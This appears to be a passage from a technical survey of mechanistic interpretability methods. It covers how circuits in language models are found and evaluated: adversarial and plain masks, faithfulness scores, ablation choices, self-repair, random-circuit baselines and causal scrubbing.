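Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess circuit, 95 also appear in the prince circuit at the same position. The shared subcomponents include the pathway from "lost" to a pronoun but, as expected, not the ones that carry female gender. The true overlap could be larger, because the lower penalty for the prince prompt may have kept some subcomponents that the higher penalty excluded for the princess prompt.

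The plain search again found six subcomponents, with a penalty coefficient of 1.0. As before, four lead from the noun through layer 0 and the attention of layer 3, and two respond to "lost". Yet the two six-part circuits have no subcomponent in common. For the verb, the princess circuit uses a pair in layer 2 and the prince circuit uses a pair in layer 0, although the larger princess circuit contains both pairs. The larger circuits show that the model uses much the same machinery for both sentences, and that the plain search kept a different part of it each time. Someone who compared only the small circuits would wrongly conclude that the model handles "lost" in two different ways.

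The four subcomponents that lead from "prince" are less specific to gender than their counterparts for "princess". They are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model may predict "his" by default. As support, they ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the prince circuit, and the model predicted "his".

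That experiment is weak evidence for a default, because it also removed the pathway that carries female gender. The search had chosen the six subcomponents for their ability to produce "his", and nothing was left that could produce "her". The removal experiment in the full model is better evidence, because the model switched to "his" after losing one subcomponent of the gender pathway, with every other subcomponent still in place.

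### Closing a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues' other worked example is the prompt `<u, v>`, in which the model has to close an angle bracket. After "v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. The adversarial search, run for 4,000 steps with a penalty coefficient of 0.05, kept 158 subcomponents.

Here they tested more of the circuit by removing parts of it from the full model:

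| Removed from the full model | Probability of the closing bracket |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| One MLP subcomponent in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| One MLP subcomponent in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| The circuit's attention outputs at "v" in layer 1 | 0.015 |
| The circuit's attention outputs at "v" in layer 2 | 0.02 |
| The circuit's attention outputs at "v" in layer 3, except one | 0.498 |

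The two MLP subcomponents have the largest direct attributions to the closing bracket. Without them, the model shifts probability to other closing symbols, so it still has the information that something is open, but not which kind of bracket. The subcomponent in the last row is an exception. It has strong links to many others, and removing it ruins the prediction, probably because it sets the general scale of the activity and not because it carries information about brackets.

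The attention step in layer 2 builds on the one in layer 1. Layer 1 moves information about the opening bracket to "v", partly by attending to previous words and partly through a mechanism that responds to formatting symbols. At "v", this information helps trigger a layer 2 query for an opening delimiter, and the attention heads then retrieve the delimiter's type. The results of removing each layer's outputs fit this account. Without the layer 2 outputs, the probability of a closing round bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of a closing square bracket from 0.015 to 0.075. Without the layer 1 outputs, the model's predictions don't favor any particular kind of bracket, and its top prediction is the end of the text, at 0.056.

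Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the layer 1 attention outputs from the 158-part circuit instead of from the full model. The circuit still gave the closing bracket a probability of about 1.000 with plain masks, but only 0.021 with adversarial masks. Both tests used the same circuit, so the difference comes entirely from how the masks treated the subcomponents outside it.

This is the paper's strongest evidence for adversarial masks, because the full model provides an independent check. Removing these outputs from the full model cuts the probability to 0.015, so they matter. The adversarial test gives a similar probability, 0.021, whereas the plain test would have classified the outputs as unnecessary. An adversary lowers most probabilities to some extent, so the closeness of the match may be partly luck, but the plain result is clearly wrong.

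The plain search made this mistake. It kept 14 subcomponents for the same prediction, and the main path through them runs from the opening bracket through layer 0, the attention of layer 2 and the MLP blocks of layers 2 and 3. This path bypasses the attention of layer 1, which the full model needs to make the prediction. The circuit fails completely under attack.

### How much of the size difference comes from the masks

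The difference between 150 and six subcomponents for "her" overstates the effect of the masks. The weights on the reconstruction terms add up to 1 in both runs, but the penalty coefficient was 0.09 in the adversarial run and 1.0 in the plain run. Keeping a subcomponent therefore cost 11 times as much in the plain run, which would have produced a smaller circuit with any kind of mask. The bracket runs used more similar penalties:

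| Prediction | Masks | Penalty coefficient | Subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her" after "The princess lost" | Adversarial | 0.09 | 150 |
| "her" after "The princess lost" | Plain | 1.0 | 6 |
| "his" after "The prince lost" | Adversarial | 0.05 | 160 |
| "his" after "The prince lost" | Plain | 1.0 | 6 |
| Closing bracket after "v" | Adversarial | 0.05 | 158 |
| Closing bracket after "v" | Plain | 0.1 | 14 |
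| Closing bracket after "u" | Adversarial | 0.1 | 162 |

In the last row, the target is a closing bracket directly after "u", which is the model's top prediction there with a probability of only 0.119. At a penalty of 0.1, the adversarial search kept 162 subcomponents and the plain search kept 14, though for different positions. For the same position, they kept 158 and 14, but with penalties that differ by a factor of two. The adversarial circuits also stay between 150 and 162 subcomponents while the penalty doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, so the masks seem to account for most of the gap. A plain search for "her" with a penalty of 0.09 would settle this for the princess prompt. Judging by the bracket case, it might keep between ten and a few dozen subcomponents.

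In a forum post about the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues write that these results cast some doubt on the circuits that most other methods find, because those methods use random or fixed replacements instead of an adversary. The concern is reasonable, because the plain search resembles many published methods and clearly missed steps that the model needs. But the evidence comes from three prompts and one small model. Rank-one pieces also give an adversary far more to manipulate than whole attention heads do, so circuits of heads might withstand an adversary better.

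### Larger models

It is uncertain whether the method would give equally readable circuits in a larger model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models and tested whether the subcomponents had a recognizable meaning. A language model was given four texts that activated one subcomponent and one text that activated a different one, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The success rate was 37% for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. Their own method, which ties every piece of a matrix to a feature of the model's activity, scored between 57% and 68%.

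They also removed the subcomponents with the largest estimated effect on a chosen feature and measured how far the change was confined to that feature. In all three models, removing the same number of randomly chosen subcomponents confined the change at least as well on average. If the subcomponents have no clear meaning and no specific effect, a circuit made of them can't be interpreted the way the princess circuit can, however well it stands up to an adversary.

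Cao and colleagues suspect the training signal is the problem, since it travels back from the model's final output through many layers. When they added a loss at the output of the matrix itself, the scores for meaning improved in all three models but stayed close to chance in the two larger ones. But they were testing a competitor to their own method, and they decomposed single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices of their model together.

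## Measuring how well the circuit reproduces the prediction

Bushnaq and colleagues report the probability of "her" directly, as 0.586 in the full model and 0.895 in the six-part circuit with plain masks. Most papers instead convert such values into a score that places the circuit between the full model and a fully ablated one. These scores are easier to compare across prompts, but they also depend heavily on factors other than the circuit, including the two reference points.

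### The normalized faithfulness score

The usual formula is:

score = (circuit − corrupted) / (full − corrupted)

All three terms are values of the same metric, such as a logit difference. "Full" is the full model's value on the original prompt, "circuit" is the circuit's value on that prompt, and "corrupted" is the full model's value on the counterfactual prompt. If these are 4, 3 and −1, the score is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Some papers replace the corrupted value with the metric's value when the whole model is ablated. The two values are the same under counterfactual ablation, because replacing all of the model's activations with those from the counterfactual prompt gives that prompt's output, but they usually differ under zero or mean ablation.

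The formula works well when the model does much better on the original prompt than on the counterfactual one, as in indirect object identification. Wu and Barez show how it fails on three marketing questions from MMLU. Their metric here is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The counterfactual prompt keeps the options but removes the question.

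| | Full | Corrupted | Circuit | Normalized score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, 5,000 edges | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Question 2, 250,000 edges | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Question 3, 5,000 edges | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

Recalculating the normalized scores from the rounded values in the table gives slightly different results:

- Question 1: (0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16) = 0.26 / 0.12 = 2.17
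- Question 2: (0.09 − 0.39) / (0.17 − 0.39) = −0.30 / −0.22 = 1.36
- Question 3: (−0.13 − 0.53) / (0.96 − 0.53) = −0.66 / 0.43 = −1.53

On question 1, removing the question changes the metric by only 0.12, and dividing by such a small number magnifies the circuit's error. On question 2, the model does better without the question, so the denominator is negative. The circuit's score above 1 therefore means that it favors the right option less than the model does, the opposite of what its score above 1 means on question 1. On question 3, the model strongly favors the right option even without the question, perhaps because it is biased toward certain option positions. The circuit turns a nearly certain right answer into a wrong one, and the score falls far below zero.

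Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem. Wu and Barez found that the score still fluctuated widely with circuit size when they averaged it over all 152 astronomy questions. A single question with a score of 30 would raise that average by about 0.2.

### The bounded score and what it hides

Wu and Barez propose normalized deviation faithfulness, the bounded score in the table:

bounded score = 1 − min(|full − circuit| / |full − corrupted|, 1)

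The score is 1 if the circuit matches the model exactly, and 0 if the circuit's error is at least as large as the effect of corrupting the prompt. On question 1, the error is 0.14 and the effect of corruption is 0.12, so the score is 0. On question 2, the error is 0.08 and the effect is 0.22, which gives a score of 0.64 from the rounded values. On question 3, the error is 1.09 and the effect is 0.43, so the score is again 0.

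The bounded score is more stable, but it gives the same value to very different circuits. Normalized scores of 0.7 and 1.3 both become 0.7, so a reader can't tell whether the circuit is too weak or too strong. Questions 1 and 3 both get 0, although the error on question 3 is almost eight times as large and reverses a confident answer. The score also still depends on the denominator, so an error of 0.14 gets 0 on question 1 but would get 0.67 on question 3. The circuit that scores 0.68 on question 2 keeps only about half of the model's preference for the right option.

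Even uninformative circuits average above 0. On MMLU, random circuits averaged between 0.1 and 0.2, because a few come close to the model's value by chance and the lower limit of 0 keeps bad misses from offsetting them. The average of 0.6 for best-of-N circuits should be compared with that baseline.

The bounded score seems to measure something useful. Wu and Barez repeated their gender-bias experiment with one circuit for each of 50 prompts. Zeroing the gender features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.91 for circuits that scored above 0.8, and by 0.32 for the rest. The prompts in the first group started with a slightly larger bias, but the gap is too small to explain the result.

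### The KL-normalized score

The same idea works with KL divergence from the full model:

score = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(everything removed)

This score requires neither a right answer nor a contrast token. It can't exceed 1, so an overconfident circuit scores lower. It has no lower limit. Tsui and colleagues report a method whose circuits averaged −0.05 on new exam questions, slightly worse than no circuit.

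The denominator again affects the score, because a more damaging ablation can raise it even when the circuit's own KL stays about the same. The six-part princess circuit, for example, has a KL of at least 0.32 nats. If removing everything gave a KL of 4 nats, the circuit's score could be as high as 0.92, but if removing everything gave 0.5 nats, the score could be at most 0.36.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that the circuit answers correctly. Tsui and colleagues accepted circuits with a score above 0.8, but these circuits kept only about 74% of the model's accuracy on the questions used for the search.

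### Scores over all circuit sizes

A single number can also summarize a search method's results over all circuit sizes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which does this for four models on indirect object identification, arithmetic, questions about the color of an object, and school science questions. With f(k) as the normalized score of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges, the benchmark calculates two areas:

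CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, from k = 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find components helping the model give the right answer. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0 if circuits of every size match the model. The benchmark measures f at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and joins the points with straight lines. A head or MLP block counts as all of its outgoing edges, which puts methods that select whole nodes at a disadvantage.

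If a method's circuits score 0 at every size up to 50% of the edges and 1 for the full model, the CMD is about 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits in the benchmark have similar CMDs, from 0.68 to 0.75.

The next table gives results for some of the main methods. Most come from a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition. The CMD values for whole nodes come from Mueller and colleagues.

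| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small: CMD | CPR | Object colors, Qwen-2.5: CMD | CPR | Easy science, Llama-3.1: CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, mean replacement | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Plain gradient, counterfactual replacement | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.08 | 1.16 | 0.11 | 1.04 |
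| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, whole nodes | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.04 | 1.19 | – | – |
| Stable-sign selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.08 | 1.04 | – | – |

The last two methods were competition entries. The hybrid ensemble, from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), averages the edge scores of three gradient methods and a learned-mask search that starts from gradient scores. Stable-sign selection drops edges whose scores change sign when the researchers resample the data. Both improve on the earlier methods in some cases, but no method is best in every case.

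The CMD and CPR in one row can't come from the same circuits, so a method's CMD doesn't measure the circuits behind its CPR. The average of f can exceed 1 by no more than its average distance from 1, so a CPR of 1.85 would require a CMD of at least 0.85, but the table lists 0.03. Presumably, the benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

Both measures also give little weight to small circuits. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is about 325, already more than most people could read. Circuits below that size contribute at most 0.01 to CMD, unless they overshoot or score below zero. A researcher who wants a readable circuit for one prediction learns more from the curve at the sizes of interest than from its area.

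*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying components that lower the right answer's score, because including them lowers f. The objection is fair if the aim is to rank components. But a circuit that consists mostly of such components doesn't reproduce the model's prediction, and CMD should reflect that.

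A total over all prompts can also hide how a circuit behaves when the model is wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore separates the benchmark's prompts by whether the model answers correctly. On the harder science questions, Llama gets 122 of the 586 test questions wrong and Gemma gets 237 wrong.

### How the score depends on the evaluation

The finding that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers calculate them comes from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They re-evaluated the indirect object identification circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. That figure came from replacing whole heads with their mean activity, separately at each position. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

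- Removing edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activity with its value on another prompt, instead of the mean, lowered it.
- Ignoring token positions lowered it.
- Calculating the mean over more prompts raised it.

When the test used edges and treated positions separately, the median score was well above 100%. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, which makes this version the most direct test of their hypothesis.

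The three-component example from the section on ablation shows why the replacement matters so much. On "The princess lost", the gender, verb and constant components contribute 2, 3 and 1.5 to the logit difference between "her" and "the". A circuit that keeps only the gender component scores:

| Ablation | Full | Everything removed | Circuit | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 6.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
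| Mean | 6.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.44 |
| Zero | 6.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.31 |

These scores are all valid, but each measures how well the circuit does a different job. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". One of the transformer's edges carries only information about token positions. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Conmy and colleagues had searched for the circuit with resampling and compared the result with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and their methods seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the reference circuit, and adapted every method to work with edges, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

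The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000% on the two prompts, for an average of 538%. The bounded score, with a corrupted value of 0, averages 0.38.

Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts before calculating a percentage. Miller and colleagues found that calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a substantially higher result, and that a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

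Later work has dealt with this in different ways. Mueller and colleagues fix the counterfactual for every prompt and keep a private test set, so scores on their benchmark are comparable with one another but not with scores from elsewhere. Seth and colleagues' toolkit reports six diagnostics, with matched baselines, instead of a single score. Using several scores can reveal a disagreement that one would hide, but the researcher still has to decide which ablation fits the question. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for a circuit that should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that should include only the choice between names.

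### Scores above the full model's

A score above 1 means that the circuit behaves differently from the model, so a higher score is not always better. This often happens because the search has left out components that lower the target's score. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill", which can continue with a comma or with "was". A circuit of 65 learned features in Pythia-70M scored 3.48, which they took as a sign that it lacked many important features that counteract the ones it included. Adding features moved the score toward 1 slowly and unevenly, and it took many hundreds of them to get close.

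The shrinking residual stream or replacement activity that happens to favor the target can also cause overshoot. A score above 1 doesn't distinguish between these causes, so the researcher has to check what the circuit omits and whether freezing the normalization removes the excess.

CPR rewards circuits that overshoot the model's effect. Integrated gradients reached a CPR of 3.20 on indirect object identification in Gemma-2, so the circuits had on average about three times the model's effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in October 2026 that another method, MAttr, scored higher than theirs on CPR mostly through overshoot. Their circuits did far better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 over twelve combinations of model and task, compared with 0.92 for MAttr.

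But penalizing overshoot doesn't guarantee a better choice of circuit. Suppose the princess model gives "her" a probability of 0.05 with everything ablated. With plain masks, the six-part circuit has a normalized score of 1.58 and a bounded score of 0.42, while the 150-part circuit has scores of 1.77 and 0.23. The small circuit therefore gets the better bounded score, even though it fails under adversarial ablation.

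### Scores that repeat the search

A search that minimizes KL under counterfactual ablation will usually find a circuit that scores well on that metric. A low KL therefore shows that the search worked, but it doesn't independently test the circuit. The problem is worse when researchers use the same score to pick the best of several candidates and to report the result, as in best-of-N search.

The benchmark evaluates every circuit with counterfactual ablation. On GPT-2 small, the plain gradient method had a CMD of 0.03 when it also used counterfactual replacement to score edges, but 0.29 with mean replacement. Mueller and colleagues expected such a gap, partly because searching with counterfactual replacement more closely resembles the evaluation. On a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, mean replacement was slightly better at finding the circuit's edges, with an area under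 the ROC curve of 0.78 compared with 0.73 for counterfactual replacement. This is only one small model, but the result suggests that part of the large difference in CMD comes from the match between search and evaluation.

A single prompt leaves no held-out data, but the researcher can still test the circuit with a different loss and ablation. For example, they can score a circuit found with KL and counterfactual ablation by its logit difference under mean ablation. A lower score doesn't prove the circuit is bad. The gender-only circuit above drops from 1.00 to 0.44 because mean ablation also removes part of the verb's contribution. But the researcher should be able to say which missing components account for the drop.

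### What to report

The most useful numbers are the raw metric values for the full model, the circuit, and the model with everything removed. A reader can calculate the normalized and bounded scores from these, but not the reverse. The raw values need enough decimal places, as the small mismatches in the MMLU examples show.

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation, and found that seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. Recomputing a score requires these choices and several others:

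- the exact prompt and counterfactual prompt as tokens, the target position, and the target and contrast tokens;
- the metric, and for several prompts, whether the average comes before or after the division, along with the spread and the worst case;
- the unit of the circuit, and whether the test removes nodes, edges or whole paths;
- the replacement values, including the texts behind any mean;
- whether the mask differs by position;
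- whether the test inserts replacement activity into the original run or original activity into the counterfactual run, and whether it changes the circuit or everything else;
- any parts that the circuit gets for free, such as the embedding and first layer in Hanna and Mueller's Pythia circuits, and any frozen normalization or rescaled logits;
- the number of components kept, the total number available, and the score of random circuits of the same size;
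- the loss and ablation used in the search, and how many candidate circuits the researcher tried before choosing this one.

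## Testing whether the model really uses the circuit

A circuit can reproduce a prediction even if the model makes that prediction in another way. The search can find such a circuit because it compares a vast number of combinations of components and keeps one with a low loss, measured with most of the model ablated. The six subcomponents that give "her" a probability of 0.895 passed this kind of test, although they leave out the step that directs the model's attention to "princess".

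Ablation also changes how the remaining components behave, because it replaces some of their inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this "context distortion" and tested whether it misleads researchers who compare circuits. They paired circuits of equal size from the same search method. For each pair, they checked which circuit had the lower KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, and which gave the model's answers more often on 100 new prompts. On four language tasks, with activity from other prompts as the replacement, the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on the new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. The difference in answers was usually small, averaging less than two percentage points. With zeros as the replacement, the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse in 38% to 44% of pairs.

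Geng and colleagues then selected 100 wrong rankings and restored the model's original activity on some of the excluded edges, without changing the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, and in 60 of them restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough. They tried up to 50 random selections per pair, so some reversals could have happened by chance, but they counted a reversal only if it also held on new prompts. Even the better circuit in each pair had only been shown to work under ablation, so we can't tell from the ranking which circuit the model uses.

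### Removing the circuit

A second test is to ablate the circuit and keep everything else, rather than keeping only the circuit. If the model still makes the same prediction, something outside the circuit can produce it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the same normalized score for both tests. For a perfect circuit, the score is 1 when only the circuit is kept and 0 when it is ablated.

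Gao and colleagues call this test "inverse pruning". Their circuits contain only a tiny fraction of a model's nodes, but removing them sharply increased the model's loss on the task. Removing larger circuits increased the loss slightly more.

Yu and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-2 small with zero ablation. The table compares their method, DiscoGP, with ACDC.

| Task | Method | Edges in the circuit | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
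|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | ACDC | 3.0% | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Grammatical agreement | DiscoGP | 3.0% | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| Indirect object | ACDC | 2.5% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Indirect object | DiscoGP | 2.0% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Factual questions | ACDC | 2.6% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Factual questions | DiscoGP | 2.1% | 98.5% | 0.3% |

Indirect object identification is a choice between two names, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The model performs at chance when ACDC's circuit is removed, but the circuit alone also performs at chance. A circuit can therefore pass the removal test without being able to make the prediction. The comparison also disadvantages ACDC, because its search replaced activity with values from other prompts rather than zeros, while DiscoGP was trained to get a low score in the last column.

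Accuracy below chance doesn't mean the circuit is better. On grammatical agreement, which is also a choice between two words, the model without DiscoGP's circuit is right only 26% of the time. It picks the wrong word more often than random guessing would, so the remaining components still carry information about the answer.

### Backup components

A prediction can also survive the removal of a circuit because other components change their behavior. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. In the indirect object identification task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this compensation to two heads that normally lower the correct name's score. When the name mover heads are ablated, these two heads attend less to that name and suppress it less, while backup heads attend to it more and copy it.

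Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the target's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and for the same head it varied widely from one token to the next. On some tokens it exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablating the head raised the logit. We therefore can't use an average over many texts to estimate how much self-repair to expect on one prediction.

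Some of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from normalization, which scales up the other components' output when the residual stream shrinks. For a head whose output goes straight to the final normalization:

change in logit = (S / S′ − 1) × original logit + (S / S′) × change in direct contribution

S and S′ are the numbers that the normalization divides by before and after the ablation. If the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is only 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

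*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites redundant pathways as one reason researchers rarely find strictly necessary circuits. To tell an unused circuit from one with backups, a researcher can remove the circuit while holding all other components and the normalization at their original values, so that the backups can't react. If the prediction now fails, the circuit was contributing to it, and the backups had compensated when the circuit was removed without these controls.

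The removal test can also make a component look more relevant than it is. The February 2026 replication of Gao and colleagues' work ablated nodes one at a time and checked whether the 20 or so most damaging ones were in the circuit. All the circuits examined did poorly on this test. But the missing nodes often had dense activity with no clear meaning, and the replication suggests that they may only keep the model's activity in its normal range. If so, many unrelated predictions would need them too, and leaving them out of the circuit matters little.

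### Comparing with random circuits

Random circuits of the same size show how much of a result comes from size alone. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) studied how three models answer questions from a supplied text. With a random circuit, the probability of the answer fell to between 0.045 and 0.081. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits did better than all 100 random edge sets it was compared with.

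This test is easy to pass. If a random set contains 1% of a model's edges, any given path of three edges has a one-in-a-million chance of being included, so the set connects the input to the output very poorly. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses a harder test, in which the random circuits are built from complete paths. It examines two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found by hand. One of these four performs induction, meaning it continues a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text, for example completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

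Three of their tests are deliberately strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

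| Test | Compiled circuits | Induction | Docstring | Indirect object | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and 20% of those in the indirect object circuit with little effect on faithfulness, so neither circuit was minimal. Even so, both were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges.

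Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But with counterfactual ablation, removing the greater-than or indirect object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This probably happens because a mixture of activity from two prompts can push the output further away than a complete swap. The anomaly disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

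The equivalence test counts only how often the circuit scores above or below the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the data showed no clear violation, which is more likely with few prompts.

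Both of these tests need a dataset, but minimality and the comparisons with random circuits work on one prompt because the samples are edges or circuits rather than prompts. With 100 random circuits, the circuit being tested has to beat at least 96 to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it beats at least 90% of all random circuits.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

A comparison with random circuits still favors the circuit under test, because a search selected it from many candidates. A fairer control is to run the same search on a network where it should find nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people, and a standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to human emotions. The paper cites work in which circuit searches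 returned explanations even for networks with random weights. It recommends comparing every result with one from such a network, or from a milder variant such as a partly trained model.

The replication of Gao and colleagues' work kept the trained model and changed the target instead. In the ordinary task, the prompt contains "when", a name and an action, and the model predicts "he" or "she". The replication replaced these targets with words that make no sense there, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05, which means the circuit typically gave these words a probability above 0.95. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the real task.

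The circuit could use the model's real ability to detect gender, but the link from gender to "is" or "when" came from the search. A model with only 1,000 nodes has more than 10⁵⁷ subsets of 30 nodes, so some will have side effects that help with the task. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore weak evidence that the model performs the task.

### How pruned circuits differ from the model

The replication found three other problems in circuits for sensible tasks. One circuit for "he" and "she" omits an attention pattern that the full model uses, in which a head in layer 1 attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so its attention is uniform. The circuit still works because its value nodes are active almost only on names, so an even average over all the tokens picks up the name's gender. The princess circuit with six subcomponents has the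 same omission.

Pruning can also change what a node represents. In the task that requires "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, one node is negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another node in the circuit detects the gender of the first name at the last token and suppresses "him" accordingly, but in the full model its activity there doesn't depend on the first name. In a circuit that chooses between a period and a question mark, one node detects questions, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question. Pruning changes the inputs to all these nodes, so descriptions based on the circuit can be wrong about the full model.

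The last problem is that a circuit can fail on new prompts. Of the 100 searches for a circuit that chooses between "him" and "her", each with a different random seed, 77 reached the target loss of 0.15. On prompts with two names of the same gender, which the searches hadn't used, the full model gives the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, counting only "him" and "her". Many of the 77 circuits scored close to zero, because they had learned to choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name's gender. The full model can't be relying on that rule, or it would also fail on the new prompts.

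A single prompt gives even less protection, because many more rules fit one example.

### How far these problems extend

In defense of the sparse-model work, the nonsense circuit was about three times as large as the real one, so the search did distinguish between the tasks to some extent. This suggests using the circuit found for a nonsense target as a baseline and giving weight to a real circuit only if it is much smaller.

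The replication also used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Mean ablation may give more faithful though larger circuits, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent all four problems. For example, if it replaces every query and key with a constant, the attention pattern still can't change with the prompt.

The replication's author attributes the results to the pruning algorithm and doesn't take them as evidence against training sparse models. That is fair, but the claim that sparse models have smaller circuits depends on the same algorithm. The author therefore suggests repeating the comparison with a search that produces more faithful circuits.

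The best evidence for Gao and colleagues' circuits comes from a prediction about the unpruned model. Their circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model does make this mistake. It also closes a flat list as if it were nested when an earlier code comment contains unmatched open brackets. These experiments involve no ablation, and the circuit wasn't selected for its ability to predict such errors. The effect of long lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability.

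### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests what a circuit's components are supposed to represent as well as which ones matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, starts from a precise hypothesis and makes every replacement that the hypothesis implies is harmless. Suppose the claim is that one component carries the gender of "princess", another responds to "lost", and nothing else matters. The test would then do the following:

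1. Replace the gender component's activity with its activity on another prompt with a female noun, such as "The lady slept".
2. Replace the verb component's activity with its activity on another prompt with the same verb, such as "The king lost".
3. Replace everything else with its activity on a random prompt.
4. Apply the same procedure to the inputs of each important component, back to the embeddings.

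If the hypothesis is right, the model should still predict "her", even though its activity now comes from several other sentences. A plain ablation test includes only the third step.

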